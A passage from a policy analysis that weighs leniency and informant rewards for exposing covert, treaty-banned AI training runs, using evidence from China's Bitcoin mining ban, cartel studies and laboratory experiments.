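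Many owners would have too little at stake to seek an exemption from fines. Cartel members are usually established companies that face large fines, whereas a volunteer in a run like Pluralis-8B may have contributed one graphics card. If the likely fine is a few hundred dollars, an exemption is not worth consulting a lawyer about. Raising penalties for everyone would be harsh on people who barely understood what they had joined. Basing penalties on how much computing power each owner supplied and how much they knew would be more sensible.

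Small contributors can also leave quietly. If leaving ends their liability, they are better off leaving than reporting whenever a report would be any burden to them and bring no reward. A treaty could keep former participants liable for a few years but grant them leniency if they report, so that someone who leaves out of guilt or after a quarrel with the organizer would also have a reason to report.

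Leniency is also harder to arrange when a run crosses borders. An owner in Canada who reports a run to Canadian officials may still face charges in the United States, where other nodes are. If the foreign penalty were half the full amount, the threshold in the example would go back up from 17 to 61 percent. Member states would have to honor one another's exemptions and use a single queue, preferably kept by the treaty body, so that two owners in different countries could not both be told they were first. Owners in countries outside the treaty have no penalty to escape, so leniency gives them no reason to report and only a reward might.

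Organizers are the hardest case for a leniency policy. They have the best evidence, and other participants would trust them less if they could trade it for leniency. Excluding organizers would make them the only participants the others could count on never to report. But an organizer with a right to immunity could recruit dozens of owners, train the model, and then turn everyone else in. A reasonable compromise would be to offer organizers a reduced sentence, but no reward, if they hand over every copy of the model.

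Rewards would also attract false reports. A competitor might accuse a company to get its servers searched, and a hostile state might send hundreds of invented tips to keep inspectors busy. Even confessions can be hard to assess, as Hagen's dubious examples from famous conspiracy cases show. If inspectors could make 18 visits a year, as under the American-Russian arrangement Rahman cites, and nine tips in ten were false, they would reach about two real sites. The treaty body would need to ask for evidence before sending inspectors, pay only after confirming a violation, and penalize people who fabricate tips.

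Leniency does not work in a state that runs the project itself. The state would not punish people for taking part, so F is close to zero, while k may include a long prison sentence for treason. By the inequality, a participant reports only if R is greater than k, no matter how likely exposure is. Money alone would rarely be enough. Asylum for the whole family reduces k, but only for people who can leave the country. The state also threatens all its employees in the same way, so their decisions to stay silent are strongly correlated, and a larger staff adds little to the risk of exposure.

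### Existing models for rewards

The closest existing model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program. *Issue Brief*, by the think tank IAPS, credits it with helping to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. This is good evidence that insiders come forward when the law pays and protects them, but we can't calculate the reporting rate p from it because nobody knows how many informed people stayed silent.

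Congress is considering a similar program for chips. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. PolicyRisk's summary, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, describes the main terms of the House version:

- informants receive 10 to 30 percent of a collected fine if it exceeds $1 million;
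- people who are not US citizens can qualify;
- people who report together share the award;
- employees can sue an employer who retaliates;
- a fund called the Export Compliance Accountability Fund pays the awards.

The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed its version unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner. A House committee had approved a companion bill on April 22, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but the full House does not appear to have voted on it by early December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

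Even if it passes, the act would cover a banned training run only if someone had exported the chips illegally. Rahman recommends a parallel program for unauthorized training. In the 34-node run, fines equal to the value of the hardware would total about $31 million, and an informant could receive between $3 million and $9 million. For the two-node run, the award would be $160,000 to $480,000, which may not be enough to persuade an engineer who expects never to work in the field again.

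Some of the act's terms would need changing. If the $1 million minimum applied to each owner separately, a fine equal to the value of one $900,000 node would earn the informant nothing, so the treaty body should add up the fines from the whole run. It should also be able to pay informants from a common fund when it cannot collect the fines, since some owners may be anonymous or live abroad. Employees should still be able to share awards, because they may feel safer reporting together. For leniency, a fixed order is better, because owners who could all claim the same exemption together would have less reason to report quickly.

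### Possible terms for compute owners

MIRI says its draft treaty provides "incentives and safe harbor" for researchers who report secret operations. But the draft has no leniency clause for compute owners who took part in them. The following terms would add one.

| Possible term | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption for the first owner to report | Makes waiting risky | Makes it cheaper to join a very small group |
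| Smaller reductions for the next few | Brings in more evidence | Reduces total penalties |
| Leniency stays open after a first raid | Leads inspectors to the other nodes | Some owners may wait for a raid |
| One queue that binds all member states | Protects owners from charges abroad | States must give up some control over prosecutions |
| Award of 10 to 30 percent of all fines, backed by a common fund | Reaches employees, landlords and owners outside the treaty | Attracts false reports |
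| Continued liability for owners who leave | Makes leaving quietly less attractive | Hard to enforce against anonymous owners |
| Reduced sentence but no award for organizers | Obtains the best evidence without rewarding entrapment | Organizers may prefer to stay silent |
| Asylum and relocation | Protects people from hostile states | Helps only those who can leave |

Awards would matter most for a single company with many sites. Its engineers have salaries and careers to lose, its technicians may have done nothing that requires leniency, and neither group has contributed hardware. For independent owners, the exemption for the first reporter would be the most valuable addition to the draft. The treaty body would give up almost nothing unless someone used the exemption, and every owner invited to join a banned run would have to consider that any of the others might use it.

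## Evidence from China's Bitcoin mining ban and from cartels

No covert decentralized training run had come to light by early December 2026, so there is no direct record of how often participants expose one. Illegal Bitcoin mining and price-fixing cartels offer indirect evidence. After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners carried on at scattered sites, which helps show how long forbidden hardware can keep running. Cartel members can betray one another, as node owners could, and economists have studied hundreds of cartels and how leniency affected them.

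### China's share of mining before and after the ban

Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and whoever finds it earns new bitcoins. A machine's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 guesses per second. Most miners belong to a pool, a service that combines their work and splits the income among them. The pool's operator can see the internet address from which each miner connects.

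The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research group, used location data from mining pools to estimate how much mining took place in each country. The data came from four pools with about 37 percent of the network's computing power (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021). The figures from July 2021 onward come from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

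| Month | China's measured share of world mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban in June 2021, so the ban can't explain the whole decline. But it did make many miners switch off. The hash rate of the whole network dropped to 57 EH/s on June 27, less than a third of its level before the ban, and took until December to recover. Researchers estimate this rate from how quickly the network solves puzzles, so miners can't change the estimate by hiding where they are.

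The figure of zero is much less believable. China's measured share went from nothing to 22 percent in a single month, and miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites so fast. Cambridge Judge Business School thinks it more likely that many Chinese miners had kept going all summer through foreign proxy servers, which made them appear to be abroad, and then switched to local proxies as they grew more confident. Its *Geographic shift* had already cited rerouted connections to explain the surprisingly large shares of Germany and Ireland, where there was little or no evidence that mining had grown.

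The published numbers support this explanation. Dividing a country's hash rate by its share of the network gives a network total of about 121 EH/s in August and 137 EH/s in September. The network grew by 16 EH/s while measured mining in China grew by 30 EH/s, so measured mining elsewhere must have fallen by about 14 EH/s. The United States accounts for roughly 5 EH/s of that fall, based on the September share reported in South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Miners abroad had little reason to shut down in a month when the industry was recovering, so many of the machines that "returned" to China had probably been there in August. A change in which miners used the four pools could also explain part of the shift.

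Cambridge lists scattered, small-scale sites and electricity from outside the public grid among the main ways miners survived the ban. Its source for the scattered sites is a CNBC news report, since the pools' data don't include the size of sites. NBC Washington carried what appears to be the same report, which describes a miner nicknamed Ben who had spread machines over several sites so that none stood out on the grid. An industry insider told the South China Morning Post that others did the same. The Block's *China crypto mining crackdown* adds that small operations, including some in people's homes, were multiplying while many large mines closed. These accounts are good evidence that miners scattered their machines, but they don't show how many mines would have survived without doing so.

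### Mining in China since 2025

Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported that China had 14 percent of world mining at the end of October 2025, a figure from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), which put Chinese mining at 145 EH/s. Another data company, CryptoQuant, estimated 15 to 20 percent. Hashrate Index belongs to the mining services company Luxor, which combines pool data with information on machine sales and software, according to Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power*. The drop from Cambridge's 21 percent to Luxor's 14 percent may therefore be partly due to the change of method.

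Sales figures are a useful check because they don't depend on internet addresses. Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, earned 2.8 percent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. China still allows companies to make and sell the machines, so miners who ignored the ban had no trouble buying new ones.

The authorities do sometimes enforce the ban. In December 2025, shutdowns in Xinjiang took about 400,000 machines offline. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot 2026) estimates that Chinese mining fell from 145 to 125 EH/s, which was 11.7 percent of the world total. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 115 EH/s, and Philpot attributes the decline over the past year to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. But a low Bitcoin price was also pushing miners out worldwide. Between the first and third quarters, mining fell by 8 percent in China and 12 percent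 worldwide, so China's share rose slightly, to 12.2 percent. These figures don't clearly show that enforcement after the December shutdowns reduced mining more than the low price did.

Spreading machines across many sites can't be the only reason so much mining has survived. If the machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, 115 EH/s requires between 2 and 3.5 gigawatts, several times the power of the 700-megawatt mine that thermal satellites photographed in the United States. Electricity companies could hardly overlook that much total demand, even if each site were small. Local officials probably tolerate some of the mining, because it brings in income from energy and data centers that would otherwise go unused. Reuters quotes a miner in Xinjiang who says that much of the region's energy cannot be sent elsewhere, and a source at a machine maker who points to local governments that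 had built too many data centers.

A province that profits from its data centers might treat a training ban in the same way, even if the national government meant to keep its promise. This risk to a treaty differs somewhat from the one that advocates of the hiding argument have in mind. Sometimes the state exempts itself from its own ban. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its hash rate rose by about 20 percent over the quarter. According to a specialist whom Philpot cites, the state runs most of the country's mining and directs its crackdown at private operators.

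### Whether tip-offs closed mines

In May 2021, the planning agency of Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China, asked the public to report cryptocurrency mines. Caixin Global's *China hits cryptocurrencies with double whammy* (2021) reports that the request covered mines disguised as data centers, companies that obtained electricity illegally, and businesses that provided services to miners. A treaty body could usefully ask for reports of service providers too, because suppliers and maintenance companies visit many sites.

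At least one tip led to a large seizure. That September, officials in the city of Bayannur found 10,100 mining machines in a warehouse at a government-run business park. AMBCrypto quotes an official statement that "reports from the masses" had led them there, although the statement does not mention the reporting line from May. Cryptonewz's *Inner Mongolia Seizes 10,100 Mining Rigs From Government Tech Park* (2021) reports 45 closed projects in the region, but it is unclear how many of the other 44 began with a tip.

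The Bayannur case also suggests that people can notice machines that instruments do not detect. News reports put the site's consumption at 1,104 kilowatt-hours, presumably meaning 1,104 kilowatts. That is about 110 watts per machine, when a working one uses more than 1,000. Most of the machines must have been switched off, and Forkast's *Crypto mining players flee China latest ban kicks in* describes them as stored equipment. Electricity records would have revealed only a small part of the stock.

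Officials found many other miners through technical monitoring. In the eastern province of Zhejiang, an internet authority identified 4,699 addresses involved in mining and traced 183 of them to 78 state-owned entities (Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts dozens of state-owned entities for mining crypto*). Inner Mongolia's authorities had a complaints platform too, but they credited their progress to analyzing electricity data and network traffic (Sharma (2021), *China Crypto Crackdown*). The region also hired a contractor for $46,000 to help look for hidden mines, and the work included finding ways to tell mines from other data centers (The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia hires contractor to search for illegal crypto mining*).

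Network monitoring can detect miners more easily than it could detect a covert training run. Mining pools publish the addresses that miners connect to, so an internet provider can search its records for them. A covert run would have no published address, so monitors would probably need a captured node or an informant to know what to look for. Enforcing a treaty would therefore have to rely more on tips than enforcing China's ban did.

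### Cartel size and survival

Miners have no particular reason to inform on one another, so we can't learn from the ban whether a larger group is more likely to have a member who informs. Cartels are more like a closed group of compute owners, because every member knows that the activity is illegal and can usually identify the others.

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. Some ended because members cheated, but more often they ended because of new competitors or because members failed to renegotiate the agreement when market conditions changed. The cartels that lasted tended to have an organization that could handle such changes and monitor members.

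Levenstein and Suslow found no simple relationship between the number of members in a cartel and its survival. That seems to contradict the idea that large groups are fragile, but the records may be misleading for both small and large cartels. In an industry with two or three companies, prices can stay high without any secret agreement, so the smallest groups may never need to form a cartel. Large cartels may be easier to catch, which would make them overrepresented in studies of court cases. If so, size does increase the risk of exposure, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from these data.

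Large cartels were also fairly rare. *Market Structure and Price Collusion* (1977), by Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer, counted the members in 606 American cases from 1910 to 1972. The median was eight companies and the most common number was four. Larger groups often relied on a trade association to organize them. A banned run with 34 independent owners would be well above the usual size, and its coordinator would serve a similar role to a trade association.

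In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied about 80 convicted international cartels, separating those that authorities ended from those that fell apart on their own. Cartels were less likely to fall apart if they had a plan for compensating members when sales shifted, and more likely to if they punished suspected cheats. The equivalent danger for a training run would be a quarrel over money or access to the model, which might leave an angry owner with little reason to protect the other owners.

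In *Price Fixing* (1991), Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard used the lengths and starting dates of 184 American cartels caught between 1961 and 1988 to estimate that the authorities had a 13 to 17 percent chance of catching a cartel in any one year. As a rough guide, that rate would give a 24 to 31 percent chance of exposure over the two years of Rahman's simulated run. For a cartel of eight companies with 20 informed people in total, a 15 percent annual chance is about 0.8 percent per person per year, near the top of the 0.1 to 1 percent range that seemed plausible from past scandals.

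The rate for insiders in a training run could easily be lower. Customers and investigators uncovered some of these cartels without a confession, and the estimate covers only cartels that somebody eventually caught. A cartel also has to charge higher prices to its customers, who may complain, while a training run has no customers until somebody uses the model.

### The American leniency reform of 1993

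The United States had offered leniency to cartels since 1978, but prosecutors decided each case at their own discretion and received only about one application a year. In August 1993, the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began. It also made immunity possible after an investigation had begun and extended protection to employees who cooperated. Applications rose to about one a month.

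Nobody can count hidden cartels, so more confessions do not prove that there were fewer cartels. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) uses the timing of discoveries instead. If leniency makes existing cartels easier to catch, discoveries should jump soon after the reform. If it also discourages companies from forming new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels left to find.

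Miller examined all the Justice Department's cartel cases from 1985 to 2005 and found both the jump and the later fall. From these changes, Miller used a model to estimate that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 percent and lowered the rate at which cartels formed by 59 percent. Applying that increase in detection to Bryant and Eckard's range would raise the chance of exposure over two years to between 38 and 48 percent.

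These are large effects for a policy that costs almost nothing, but they come from one reform in one country, with no comparison group. Anything else that changed cartel enforcement in the mid-1990s could have affected the result. The later fall in discoveries might mean that the remaining cartels had got better at hiding. European evidence is weaker. Steffen Brenner's *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (2009) found that the 1996 program brought in more information and shortened investigations, but found little sign that it made cartels less stable.

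Even if Miller's estimates are right, a 59 percent reduction would leave about two-fifths of the cartels that would otherwise have formed. Competition authorities can reasonably call that a success. A similar reduction in violations would help a treaty meant to prevent every large training run, but the treaty would still need other controls.

### Leniency in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels, because the researchers can see every agreement. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, had participants in Stockholm and Rome play the managers of two competing companies. In each round, the two could discuss prices before setting them. Under the antitrust rules, discussing prices made them liable to a fine, with a 10 percent chance of detection even if neither reported the other.

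The researchers compared four sets of rules:

- With no antitrust enforcement, participants could fix prices freely.
- With fines but no leniency, fewer cartels formed, but the ones that did charged higher prices. Participants used reports to punish partners who had cheated, even though reporting also cost them a fine.
- With leniency for the first to report, still fewer cartels formed, but the survivors were more stable.
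- With a reward for reporting, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

Leniency seems to have screened out pairs who did not trust each other. The same might happen under a treaty, so that there are fewer banned runs but the groups behind them are more loyal. Rewards had a strong effect, which supports paying informants as well as sparing them punishment, at least when the reward is certain and the informant risks nothing outside the game.

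Bigoni and colleagues also tested a rule that denied leniency to the ringleader. The rule did not change how many cartels formed, but prices rose, probably because the other member had less reason to fear that the ringleader would report the cartel. This result gives some support for offering the organizer of a banned run at least a reduced sentence for reporting it.

A companion study by the same researchers, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), bears more directly on hardware that monitors can't find. When leniency was available and fines were high, fear of betrayal was enough to keep many participants from forming cartels, even though the authority had no chance of discovering one by itself. In the earlier example of 34 owners who trusted one another completely, leniency had no effect unless monitors became much more likely to detect them. The experiment suggests that such complete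 trust is uncommon among strangers, though it may be more common among owners who have known each other for years.

In *Group Size Effects on Cartel Formation and the Enforcement Power of Leniency Programs* (2009), Hamaguchi, Kawagoe and Shibata varied the number of cartel members, which two-person experiments can't do, and found that larger cartels dissolved more often. Rewards for informants also helped break up cartels, while a more generous reduction in fines made no clear difference. The group-size result is the most direct support for the claim that leniency works better in larger groups, but the groups were far smaller than 34, and the participants risked only their earnings from the experiment.

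### From miners and cartels to compute owners

Miners work independently, so raiding one mine reveals little about the others. One site closed in Bayannur had 10,100 machines, in an industry with hundreds of thousands or more. Training nodes have to exchange updates and follow the same plan, so a good tip is much more useful against a training run than against mining, because a single node or informant may lead investigators to the coordinator and then to everyone else.

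Pools coordinate miners to some extent, but a miner can easily switch pools. When Sparkpool, then the second-largest pool for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, announced in September 2021 that it would close, its miners could move their machines to another pool. Compute owners in a banned training run would have no equivalent network to join, and their work might be worthless if the coordinator disappeared before the model was finished.

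Miners also earn money almost from the first day and need to trust only the pool. The owner of a node in a banned run would depend on the organizer for payment, or on a model that might not exist for two years. That should make recruitment harder and quarrels more likely. Chinese courts have refused to enforce mining contracts, so a miner whose partner fails to pay may have no remedy. Treaty members could also refuse to enforce contracts for banned training, which would give owners another reason not to trust an organizer.

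Penalties differ as well. China's 2021 notice did not by itself make mining a crime for individuals, and miners mostly risked losing their machines and electricity supply. A treaty with heavy penalties would probably deter more people, and leniency would then be worth more to those who had already joined an illegal training run. But one government controlled the police, the grid and the internet providers throughout China, an advantage that a treaty might lack.

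Mining differs most from training in how much evasion a ban can tolerate. If China wanted to save electricity and limit financial speculation, it could accept the mines that remained, but a single successful training run could defeat a treaty that aims to prevent dangerous models. Cartel research has a similar limit, because the typical cartel in the records lasted about five years, more than twice as long as an evader would need. The records are also mostly of cartels that authorities caught.
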